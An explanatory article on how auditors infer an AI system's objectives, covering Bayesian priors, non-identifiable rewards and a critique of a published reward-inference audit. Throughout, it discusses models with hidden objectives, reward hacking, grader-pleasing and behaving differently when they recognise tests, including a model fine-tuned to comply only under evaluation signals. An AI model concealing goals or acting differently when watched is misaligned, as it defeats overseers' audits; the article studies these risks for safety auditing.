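# How much auditors' prior assumptions drive conclusions about an AI's objectives

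## What is an audit of an AI's objectives, and where do assumptions enter?

An audit of an AI's objectives investigates what an AI system is trying to achieve, as distinct from how well it performs. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody writes down the system's goals during this process, so an auditor has to infer them from evidence. The evidence alone isn't enough to determine them, so the auditor also has to rely on assumptions that don't come from the evidence.

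Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, use the term "alignment audit" for a systematic search for undesired objectives behind apparently good behaviour. They compare a model with such objectives to a corporate spy who does the job well while quietly gathering power and influence. A manager who checks only the quality of the spy's work will not detect the spying.

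An objective here means what a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. Marks and colleagues' working test is that a model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including ones not in its training. The model need not represent the goal internally, and it may have several conflicting goals.

The condition about new settings separates an objective from a collection of habits. Marks and colleagues taught a model, through invented documents, that the automated graders used in training make 52 particular errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of those errors, and it also exploited the other five. An objective of pleasing the graders would predict that result, while 47 separate habits would not.

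### How this differs from testing what a system can do

Most AI testing measures capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour under pressure.

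Measuring a tendency also requires different statistics from measuring an ability, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) explains. In the standard model of a test, more ability always raises the chance of success, but too little or too much of a tendency can cause failure. One of the paper's examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless system goes wrong by taking the third option and an overcautious one by taking the first, though both may be able to calculate the payoffs. The researchers predicted behaviour better by combining measures of tendency and ability than by using either alone.

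An audit of an AI's objectives measures how the AI tends to behave and then tries to explain why. For example, an auditor who finds that an assistant flatters people might conclude that it is trying to win approval, but other explanations may fit the same record of behaviour.

### The evidence

The most accessible evidence is behaviour, which the auditor collects by putting the system into many situations, real or staged, and recording what it does. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours trained into them, built to measure how well auditing tools work. An automated investigator tested on these models did best with tools that only send prompts and read replies, though its success varied greatly with how the behaviour was trained in.

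An auditor with access to the training data can search it for material that might have taught the system an objective. An auditor can also examine internal activations, the numbers the network computes while it works, because some patterns in them correspond to recognisable concepts. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the automated audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, meaning internal readouts linked recognising a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much this awareness shifts the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

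Finally, the auditor can fit a mathematical objective to the AI's behaviour. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) did this with a language model trained to be less toxic, and recovered a range of plausible objectives with a probability for each. This is still behavioural evidence, but to fit the objective the auditor has to write down their assumptions.

### From polite answers to a reward function

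An AI assistant's **policy** is the rule by which it picks its output. For every message the assistant might receive, the policy gives each possible reply a probability. If the assistant answers angry customers politely nine times in ten, that is a fact about its policy, and an auditor can check it by counting replies.

A **reward function** is a rule that gives each output a number, with higher numbers for outputs that the system prefers. It is the usual mathematical stand-in for an objective. The **feature space** is the set of measured properties on which the reward may depend. For the assistant these might be courtesy and correctness, with the reward a weighted sum:

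reward = (weight on courtesy × courtesy) + (weight on correctness × correctness)

Finding the objective then means finding the two weights.

The **behavioural model** is the assumed link from reward to behaviour. Suppose a polite reply earns one point more than a curt one. If the assistant always takes the best option, it will be polite every time. A more forgiving model, which Bou and colleagues use in their audit, makes the better option merely more likely:

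probability of the polite reply = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × difference in reward))

Here α measures how reliably the system picks what it prefers. A one-point difference produces the polite reply 73% of the time when α is 1 and 95% of the time when α is 3.

**Reward inference**, also called inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from behaviour to reward. An auditor who observes 73% politeness and assumes an α of 1 will infer a one-point preference for courtesy. A colleague who assumes an α of 3 will infer a third of a point from the same transcripts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every such method needs a model of behaviour, and that no realistic model will be free of error. They write mainly about people, but there is no obvious reason to expect language models to be simpler.

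### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose the auditor of the polite assistant is considering whether its objective is to help the user or to win the user's approval. Either objective would produce courteous replies nearly all the time, so the auditor stages a test in which a user who is plainly hoping for praise presents a business plan with a serious flaw. The assistant praises the plan and doesn't mention the flaw.

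The **prior** is the probability that the auditor gave each objective before the test. The **likelihood** is how probable the observed reply is if a given objective is the true one. Dividing the likelihood under one objective by the likelihood under the other gives the **Bayes factor**, and the **posterior** is the probability of each objective once the auditor has taken the reply into account. Bayes' rule connects them:

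posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Say the auditor began with a 10% probability of approval-seeking, which is odds of 1 to 9. Say also that an approval-seeking assistant would hide the flaw 60% of the time and a helpful one 10% of the time, for a Bayes factor of 6. Then:

(1/9) × (0.6/0.1) = 6/9, or a probability of 40%

An auditor who began at even odds would finish at 86% after the same reply, and one who began at 1% would finish at about 6%. All three auditors have done the arithmetic correctly. More evidence brings their estimates closer together. After three such replies, if they count as independent, the first auditor would be at 96%, the one who began at even odds would be above 99%, and the one who began at 1% would be at 69%.

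That convergence requires a Bayes factor other than 1. If two objectives predict the same behaviour in every situation the auditor can observe, each new transcript multiplies the odds between them by 1, so the posterior odds always equal the prior odds. The reward functions that an auditor cannot distinguish by observing behaviour form what statisticians call the identified set.

### Where the auditor has to assume something

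The calculation contained five assumptions, only one of which was the prior.

A Bayesian audit begins with a list of candidate objectives and divides probability only among the objectives on that list. An assistant that often gives praise might be seeking approval, or it might have picked up the habit from its training examples. If the auditor has not listed the second possibility, no amount of evidence will raise its probability above zero. But a longer list can be harder to narrow down. In a blind auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran, the team without training data faced a very large space of hypotheses and could not rule out that developers had trained each odd behaviour in directly.

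The features an auditor chooses to measure limit which objectives can be on the list of candidates. An auditor who measures courtesy and correctness but not flattery will tend to record flattery as courtesy.

The 60% and the 10% came from the behavioural model. The auditor observed only a reply and had to judge how objectives affect conduct, in this case how often an approval-seeking assistant would hide a flaw. A different judgement would have changed the Bayes factor.

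Then comes the prior over objectives, the 1 in 10.

The last assumption is how probable it must be that an assistant seeks approval before the auditor fails it. If missing an approval-seeking assistant would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to fail the assistant at any probability above 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. An auditor with a posterior of 40% would therefore fail the assistant under the first rule and pass it under the second, with the same prior and evidence.

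Bou and colleagues state most of these choices explicitly. Their candidates are all possible sets of weights on properties that a fixed, pre-trained encoder extracts from the text. Their behavioural model is the formula above with α held fixed, and their prior centres every weight on zero with the same spread. They base their verdict on a practical test instead of a probability. They retrain the original model on the inferred reward and compare the result with a model trained on the true one. They could do this because they had chosen the true reward themselves, which an auditor of a commercial system can't do.

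### Three meanings of "prior assumption"

People use the phrase for three different things, and each calls for a different remedy.

The plainest assumption is a numerical prior, such as the 10% above. Anyone who disagrees with it can rerun the calculation with another number, and it matters less as informative evidence accumulates. Real audits often leave the number out. In the "Prior expectations" section of its February *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that any model from its current training process is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. It cites its experience with earlier models, the incentives in its training, and the difficulty its researchers had in producing such models on purpose. It then adds an alignment assessment that found no evidence of such goals, and concludes that the chance is "very low". The reasoning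 follows the form of Bayes' rule, but a reader cannot tell from those words how much of the confidence preceded the assessment.

A modelling choice can also act like a prior, because the auditor fixes it in advance and it pushes the answer in one direction. However, more data of the same kind will not correct it. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, give the example of an automated judge that is biased towards long responses. If that judge is the only source of scores, scoring more examples makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

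Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes an important choice of this sort in its first claim, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. A post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, calls this the central claim because in many of the later ones, a lack of observed misalignment counts as evidence that there is little misalignment to observe.

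The conclusion of an audit can depend heavily on how often the auditor assumes a misaligned model would pass. In a hypothetical case, the auditor starts with a 5% probability of hidden misalignment and assumes that a well-aligned model always passes. A clean audit lowers that probability to about 1% if a misaligned model would pass 20% of the time, but only to 4.5% if it would pass 90% of the time. The auditor can't work out which pass rate is right from the clean audit, because it looks the same in both cases. That estimate has to come from separate tests of how well models can hide things.

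An investigator's unstated expectations are the hardest assumptions to pin down. They determine which prompts the auditor tries, which documents they open and which odd replies they re-examine, yet they may never appear in the write-up. Marks and colleagues found that searching the training data worked well in their study, but only for someone who would "know roughly what to look for". An auditor who expects flattery searches for it, and the record of that search may then show a clean result for problems that nobody looked for.

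Investigators can sometimes make such an expectation explicit. Anthropic's February case relies partly on a belief that its training tasks are too narrow to reward power-seeking, which the company acknowledges in a footnote is a "researcher-intuition-driven claim". To quantify this, Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, score the training environments from 0 to 100 for how much they might encourage power-seeking or sweeping ambitions. No environment scored above 18, excluding a small minority where the grader failed to run. The written scoring rule gives outsiders something specific to dispute, although Anthropic wrote it and the grader was the immediate predecessor of the model under audit.

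## Why can the same behaviour support different objectives?

Even if an auditor watched an AI system forever, many different reward functions would still fit its behaviour, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Some of these reward functions differ only in ways no user would notice, while others would lead the system to act very differently in a new situation.

### Differences that change nothing

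Suppose an assistant gets 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Doubling both numbers, or adding 5 to each, keeps the correct answer ahead, so an assistant that always takes its best option behaves the same way under all three rewards. If the assistant chooses noisily, doubling its rewards has the same effect as doubling α, which measures how reliably it picks what it prefers. The auditor can then learn only the product of α and the rewards.

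Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999, is less obvious. It starts from any function Φ that gives each state of affairs a number, called its potential, and changes the reward at every step:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ, the discount rate, is a number below 1 that sets how much a point earned one step later is worth now.

Suppose a coding assistant can either hand in a hasty program at once for 6 points, or write tests first for no points and hand in a better program at the next step for 10. With γ at 0.9, the careful route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the assistant writes the tests. Now suppose the state "tests written" has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0. Writing the tests then earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and handing in the program afterwards earns 10 − 5 = 5. The careful route is still worth 4.5 + 0.9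 × 5 = 9, because the deduction of 5 on leaving the state, once discounted, cancels the bonus of 4.5 for entering it. The hasty route is still worth 6, so the assistant still writes the tests.

An auditor who recovered the new reward might report that the assistant values tests for their own sake, while one who recovered the old reward might report that it cares only about good programs. Both would predict the same behaviour, so their disagreement makes no practical difference as long as circumstances stay the same.

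If the auditor knows how actions change the situation, how noisily the system chooses and how heavily it discounts the future, this ambiguity is essentially the only one left. Magnac and Thesmar proved this in 2002 for economic models of choice, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates their result for reward inference.

### Objectives that diverge somewhere else

Auditors mostly want to know what a system will do in situations they haven't tested. Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity is harmless if auditors use the inferred reward only in the environment where they inferred it. They also show that the reward isn't guaranteed to carry over to a new environment.

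One reason is that rewarding an action can lead to the same behaviour as rewarding its usual result. An assistant that sends sales emails might value each email sent at 1 point, or each reply received at 2 points. If half of all emails get a reply, sending one is worth 1 point on average either way. Suppose the reply rate then falls to 10% and the assistant loses half a point for each email it sends. The assistant that values replies stops, because the 0.2 points it now expects from each email are less than the half point it loses, while the one that values sending continues.

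The same thing can happen with helpfulness. Developers often train language models by having a person or program grade their replies. An assistant that wants to be helpful will score well. So will one that wants to look helpful to the grader, provided the grader judges correctly. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that AIs with quite different motives, including a desire for reward itself, would all behave in ways that training favours. A later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports that signs of motives resembling reward-seeking have begun to appear.

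Say an auditor gives 70% to "be helpful" and 30% to "look helpful to the grader", and has only seen situations where the grader would catch any fault. Both objectives predict the same replies, so every reply has a Bayes factor of 1:

(70/30) × 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 70/30

If two objectives predict the same replies, an auditor who starts out 70% confident in one of them will still be 70% confident after a million replies, and a colleague who starts at 20% will still be at 20%. This is why some statisticians report results for a range of priors.

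A third candidate objective can hide the problem. Suppose the auditor starts with 35% on being helpful, 15% on looking helpful and 50% on keeping replies as short as possible. A few hundred long, careful replies all but eliminate the third objective, raising the probability of "be helpful" to 70% and "look helpful" to 30%. Both probabilities have doubled, so the ratio between them still comes entirely from the prior, even though the rise to 70% looks like evidence for a helpful assistant.

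The auditor can move that ratio only by testing a situation where the two objectives would lead to different replies. One candidate is a task where the assistant believes nobody can check its work. If a helpful assistant would admit a hidden failure 90% of the time and one that wants to look helpful would admit it 30% of the time, a single admission would raise the 70% to 87.5%, and a single concealment would lower it to 25%.

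### When the system's competence is also unknown

The examples so far rest on the assumption that the system pursues its reward with some competence. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines what an observer can infer without that assumption. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the core of its mathematics applies to any agent whose competence is in doubt.

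A planner is a rule that links reward to behaviour by taking a reward function and returning a policy. An observer who already knows the entire policy still has to split it into a planner and a reward. Any pair that reproduces the policy fits the evidence, and any reward can belong to such a pair, because it can be matched with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour.

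This is also a problem for Bayes' rule. The probability of some behaviour given a reward is an average over possible planners, weighted by how plausible each one is, so it is undefined until someone specifies those weights.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They then point to three absurd, or "degenerate", pairs that do very well on this measure. For an assistant that always replies politely, they would be:

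- The assistant wants nothing. Its reward is zero everywhere, and its planner produces polite replies regardless.
- The assistant wants to do exactly what it does. Its reward is 1 for whatever its policy picks and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- The assistant wants to avoid doing what it does. Its reward is −1 for whatever its policy picks and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

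In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three degenerate pairs needs only a few lines of code beyond the policy, which makes them close to the simplest pairs possible.

Simplicity also fails to show whether an agent wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. If we start with a plausible planner and reward, then reverse both the sign of the reward and the way the planner responds to it, the two changes cancel. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. By this measure, the explanation that an AI is competently trying to help is about as simple as the explanation that it is trying to do harm but consistently acts against its own aim.

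Armstrong and Mindermann considered several ways to exclude the degenerate pairs. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the first, which runs about as fast as the policy, and under a further technical assumption it doesn't remove the other two. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because in each pair at least one of them is very simple. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow hybrids that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another elsewhere.

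### How far the argument goes

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the true pair is the single character "0" and every rival takes thousands of lines. The argument would fail in that language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. The exception is little use to an auditor, who would already need to know the true pair to design such a language.

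Their definition of comparable complexity allows the explanations to differ in length by some constant number of bits, and in the usual simplicity prior each extra bit of program halves the probability. A gap of 10 bits would make one explanation about a thousand times as probable as the other. The prior might therefore strongly favour the helper over the saboteur, but it might favour the saboteur if a different programming language were used to measure complexity.

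The claim that sensible explanations are more complex than degenerate ones is also a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that a full account of human bias would need enormous detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But a complicated explanation can be the shortest description of complicated behaviour. If a system really works by planning towards a goal, the shortest program for its policy might contain that planner and that goal. A degenerate pair built on top of that program would then be slightly longer than the true pair.

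Even so, the argument makes it hard to defend simplicity as a neutral way of choosing between objectives. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can deduce these from observation alone. People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share such assumptions.

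If a language model succeeds at thousands of tasks that people set it, an auditor can make the fairly modest assumption that it isn't systematically hopeless at pursuing its own goals. That would exclude the possibility that the model is trying to sabotage the tasks and completes them only because it gets everything backwards. Most people would grant this assumption, but the auditor should still state it in the report.

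Stronger assumptions about how a system chooses its actions rule out more objectives. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a reward of zero everywhere can explain any behaviour if the auditor assumes only that the system acts optimally, because every action is then tied for best. The noisy-choice formula that Bou and colleagues use in their audit rules out the zero reward, because under that formula a system with no preferences would choose at random. This helps only if the formula is roughly right, and a wrong behavioural model introduces its own errors.

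### What behaviour can still rule out

An auditor may be able to predict what an AI won't do without knowing its exact objective. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out when this is possible. They assume that the AI uses an internal model of cause and effect to maximise a quantity the observer can see. They also assume that this model is accurate about the effects of the AI's decisions in the environment where it was observed.

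The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original population, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%. The hospital then considers using the AI on patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the original patients had. Two internal models fit all the original data perfectly. Under one, A would work for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. Under the other, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. The observer therefore cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose for the new patients.

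The data still carry some information. Before seeing any, the observer knows only that the AI's expected advantage from choosing A over B is somewhere between −1 and 1. The data narrow that range to between −0.4 and 0.8. Because the range includes zero, neither choice can be excluded. The lower limit comes from a short sum:

(share of patients at the new level for whom A works) + (share at the new level for whom B fails) − 1

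Both shares are fractions of the whole original population, so if only 40% of it was at the new level, the sum can't rise above −0.2, whatever the outcomes. If 90% had been at that level, with A working for 80% of them and B failing for 70%, the sum would be 0.72 + 0.63 − 1 = 0.35. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose B. An observer can use behaviour to rule out a decision when the new situation was already common in the old data and the outcomes there were clear enough.

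In an audit of objectives, the observer can rarely see what the AI is maximising. Bellot and colleagues relax the assumption that the observer can, by supposing that the AI pursues a private stand-in for the patient's health. If the stand-in registers success at least 90% of the time when the real measure does, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, the range returns to between −1 and 1, and behaviour in the old environment rules out nothing in the new one. The same happens if the AI learns that conditions have changed but the observer has no idea how they changed.

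*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that an observer who knows an agent's goal can work out its beliefs about cause and effect by seeing when it switches decisions, provided the observer can watch it respond to enough changes in its surroundings. Recovering both the goal and the beliefs is impossible without further assumptions. As an example of a dangerous false belief, Levine describes a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the destination, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. A drone with an accurate map and the goal of causing accidents could do the same.

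### Systems that recognise tests

Auditors usually try to resolve ambiguity by watching the system in more situations. This works less well if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term "normative indistinguishability" for cases where different hypotheses about a system's alignment predict exactly the same observations in an evaluation.

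He illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge, but in real use they are present only half the time. One hypothetical agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Both pass every test, and another thousand layouts with guardrails would not tell them apart.

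Standard results on reward inference assume that the way an observer collects data does not affect the agent's behaviour. That assumption fails if a system recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The system can do this without any concept of being tested, by responding to any clue that is more common in tests than in ordinary use. The evaluation awareness that Anthropic measured in Claude Mythos 5.2 could be one such clue.

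Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that two hypotheses exist that agree in every test and differ elsewhere, so it is less surprising than it may sound. The dispute is over whether that assumption is realistic. To show that it can hold for a language model, he fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply perfectly when prompts explicitly signalled an evaluation and to diverge when the signal was only implicit. This proves that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a model, but not how often training does so by accident.

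He also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in use:

largest difference in the probability of any behaviour ≤ √(2 × information about being tested)

If tests and real use are equally likely, one bit of information about which is happening lets the system always tell them apart. With a leak of 0.02 bits, no behaviour could be more than 20 percentage points more common in use than in tests. That limit would be reassuring about rudeness but much less so about sabotage, where a difference of one point could be disastrous. An auditor would also need some way of measuring the leak.

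### Evidence that narrows the identified set

Watching a system in several environments can help if the environments differ enough. In the email example, an auditor could vary the reply rate and see whether the assistant keeps sending emails. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee that an inferred reward transfers to new ones, even when its exact form remains uncertain. The technical condition is that the environments' transition matrices, which list the probability of each next state, are linearly independent. This method cannot solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. It also works poorly if the system recognises all the new environments as tests.

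Knowing the discount rate matters because two rewards that are equivalent at one rate may not be at another. If the coding assistant's γ were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the careful route would be worth 5 under the original reward and the hasty one 6, so the assistant would skip the tests. Under the reshaped reward, the careful route would be worth 4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, so the assistant would write them. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the assumed discount rate can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. A developer knows the rate used in training, but the trained model may not discount future rewards at that rate.

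Other agents can provide the variety of situations needed to tell objectives apart. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) divides each agent's reward into what it wants for itself and how much it cares about others. An observer who sees only one group can't fully recover the agents' rewards, even knowing how altruistic they are. Watching them in several groups removes that ambiguity, even if the observer doesn't know the altruism levels beforehand. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner is one of the players and changes its own strategy to put the other player in new situations. It tries to learn only the part of that player's reward that matters for the game.

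An auditor can also learn more from the data already collected. *Learning from Failures* (2025) focuses on the pairs of replies that an inferred reward ranks wrongly or ambiguously, and uses them to constrain the next attempt to infer the reward. This rules out some of the infinitely many rewards that fit a language model's behaviour.

Internal evidence can separate objectives that predict identical behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand, who calls instead of folding. She may want to win money, or to flatter her opponent Bob by losing to him. To win money, she would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half. To flatter Bob, she would estimate it from his confident manner and call if it was below half. She calls either way, but an observer who could read her algorithm could tell which objective she had. This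 depends on the algorithm's variables meaning what their names suggest, and the variables in a neural network aren't named. Santos-Grueiro also regards internal evidence as a possible solution, but considers it an open problem to show that a given internal feature corresponds to robust alignment.

Suppose researchers find a certain internal pattern in 80% of models trained to please graders and 20% of models trained to be helpful. Finding it in the assistant that may only want to look helpful would be a Bayes factor of 4, raising the probability of "look helpful" to 63% from the 30% where a million ordinary replies had left it. But the researchers would have chosen the objectives of the models they trained, so the auditor would have to assume that the audited assistant represents graders in a similar way to those models.

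## How does a Bayesian audit of a language model's reward work, and what does its prior contribute?

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou and colleagues audit a detoxified language model in three stages. They infer a range of plausible reward functions, check where that range is too wide to trust, and then retrain a model on the inferred reward to see how that model behaves.

### The earlier single-estimate method

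Several of the same researchers had previously tried to recover a single reward function. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models to avoid toxic text, then searched for the reward that scored the trained models' replies above the original models' by the widest margin. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from harmless text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

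However, each of the 60 training passes on the smaller model produced a different reward. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well, but some heavily penalised toxic text while others generously rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength because a practitioner can pick whichever reward suits the task, but an auditor who has to report what a model is trying to do can't choose on that basis.

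### Where the evidence comes from

Bou and colleagues worked with open models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families. They trained a copy of each model by reinforcement learning, with an automated toxicity classifier supplying the reward. In the smaller models, the training cut the share of toxic continuations of high-risk prompts from 12–26% to about 2% or less in most cases.

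They then gave the original model (the baseline) and the trained one (the expert) the same sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000. Each model wrote a continuation of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The audit treats the expert's continuation as preferred in every pair, although the expert never compared the two.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use the same kind of pairs without a prior, and their derivation clarifies what such pairs can reveal. Up to a choice of units, the inferred reward is:

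reward = log(probability of the reply after training / probability before training) + a constant for each prompt

A reply that became twice as likely gains 0.69 over one whose probability didn't change. If the baseline already produced flattering replies and training didn't change their probability, flattery gains nothing. The method therefore recovers what training changed, which may be only part of the model's objectives. It also requires access to the baseline, which an outside auditor of a commercial model may not have.

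### The model and its prior

Bou and colleagues turn each continuation o into a list of features φ(o) by averaging the numbers that the language model uses internally to represent it. They rescale the features to have the same spread and then leave them fixed. The reward is a weighted sum, with θ standing for the list of weights:

R(o) = θ₁φ₁(o) + θ₂φ₂(o) + … = θ · φ(o)

This reward depends only on the continuation, so a sentence gets the same score whatever the prompt was.

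The likelihood comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It has the same form as the noisy-choice formula for the polite assistant:

probability that the expert's continuation is preferred = 1 / (1 + e^(−α θ · Δφ))

Here Δφ is the expert's features minus the baseline's, and α is again the reliability of the choice. The audit treats the pairs as independent, so it multiplies their probabilities.

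The prior is a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on zero and with the same variance σ₀². In symbols, θ ~ N(0, σ₀²I). Bayes' rule then gives:

posterior for θ ∝ prior for θ × (probability of pair 1) × (probability of pair 2) × …

No simple formula exists for this posterior, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with another set of independent bell curves, one per weight, each with its own mean μ and variance σ². This technique is mean-field variational inference. A computer adjusts the means and variances to maximise:

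(average log-probability of the pairs) − (divergence of the approximation from the prior)

The approximation cannot represent a link between two weights, such as "if this one is high, that one must be low".

They also split the pairs into five equal rounds. The posterior from each round becomes the prior for the next.

### How well it worked

On new pairs, the inferred reward ranked the expert's continuation above the baseline's 75.2% of the time for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3% for the 8-billion one. Guessing would give 50%. Bou and colleagues repeated the audit on models trained to be helpful, using a separate reward model as the ground truth, and got 72.5% and 72.9%. A perfect score on toxicity may not have been possible, because even the baselines usually wrote harmless text and many pairs probably contained two harmless continuations.

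The paper describes the reward as well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence come true about 80% of the time. But it measures calibration after refitting the probabilities, a step called Platt scaling. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, and a wrongly ranked pair has a squared error of at least 0.25. With 24.8% of pairs wrong, the score should be at least 0.062, yet the paper reports 0.053 for the smaller Llama model. The accuracy and the Brier score therefore can't both come from the same probabilities, and the good calibration may be due more to the refit than to the posterior.

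The second stage tests the audit's uncertainty. It divides the total into two parts:

total uncertainty = uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known + uncertainty from not knowing the reward

Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and checked whether the audit could pick out the affected outputs. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random affected output scores higher than a random unaffected one, so guessing would give 0.5. The approximate AUC was 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier, 0.63 to 0.71 for the average inferred reward, and 0.86 to 0.88 for the variance of the reward.

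That is a good detector of odd text, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from learning the objective. Under the approximation, the variance of the reward for a text is:

σ₁² φ₁(o)² + σ₂² φ₂(o)² + …

Before the audit uses any pairs, every variance equals σ₀², so the sum is σ₀² times the text's squared distance from the average text. Anyone could calculate that from the prior alone. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the reward variance and a standard measure of distance from the training texts, so the pairs may have changed this signal very little. Running the detector with the prior's variances would show how much the pairs changed it, but they report no such test.

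The third stage is to retrain the baseline with the posterior mean as its reward. The round-one posterior led to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The retrained model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With posteriors from round two onwards, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as far as it did with the true reward.

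Bou and colleagues conclude that the posterior needs to contract before anyone trains on it. But retraining uses only the posterior mean, so the posterior's width had no direct effect on the result. The round-one mean came from a fifth of the pairs, and a poor estimate from too little data would explain the hacking equally well.

Methods that produce no posterior also do well on this test. When Joselowitz and colleagues retrained their smaller model on an inferred reward, toxic continuations fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. Beigi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare their retrained models with the originals, and it preferred the retrained ones 46% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Good retraining results are evidence that a reward is useful for training, but they don't help much in choosing a prior.

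### What the prior assumed

Bou and colleagues describe their prior as an initial belief that no feature is more important than any other. The prior also makes the weights independent of each other and makes one very large weight much less plausible than many moderate ones. Its width, σ₀, sets how large a typical weight is expected to be.

The paper doesn't give values for σ₀ or α, and it reports no run with a prior of a different width or shape, so readers can't tell how much its conclusions depend on this choice. Other priors were available. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists uniform, Gaussian and Beta priors, and *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds the Laplacian, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian.

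Methods without an explicit prior may still depend on an implicit one. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that most non-Bayesian methods amount to finding the single most probable reward under some prior. For instance, the algorithm of Joselowitz and colleagues caps the overall size of the weights, which has the same effect as a prior that assigns zero probability to anything larger.

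The width matters because a prior that seems neutral can imply very strong beliefs. The smaller Llama model represents text with 2,048 numbers. If each of these is a feature, and σ₀ and α are both 1, the features of two unrelated continuations are about √(2 × 2,048) = 64 apart, and the prior's log-odds for the pair have a standard deviation of about 64. So before seeing any evidence, the auditor is 94% sure that the model prefers one continuation or the other with more than 99% reliability, while having no idea which. With a σ₀ of 0.01, the standard deviation would be 0.64, and the auditor would start out expecting most pairs to be close to a coin flip.

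Raising α has the same effect as widening the prior, since only the product of α and the rewards affects behaviour. The effect of a given width also depends on each feature's units, which is why the rescaling step matters.

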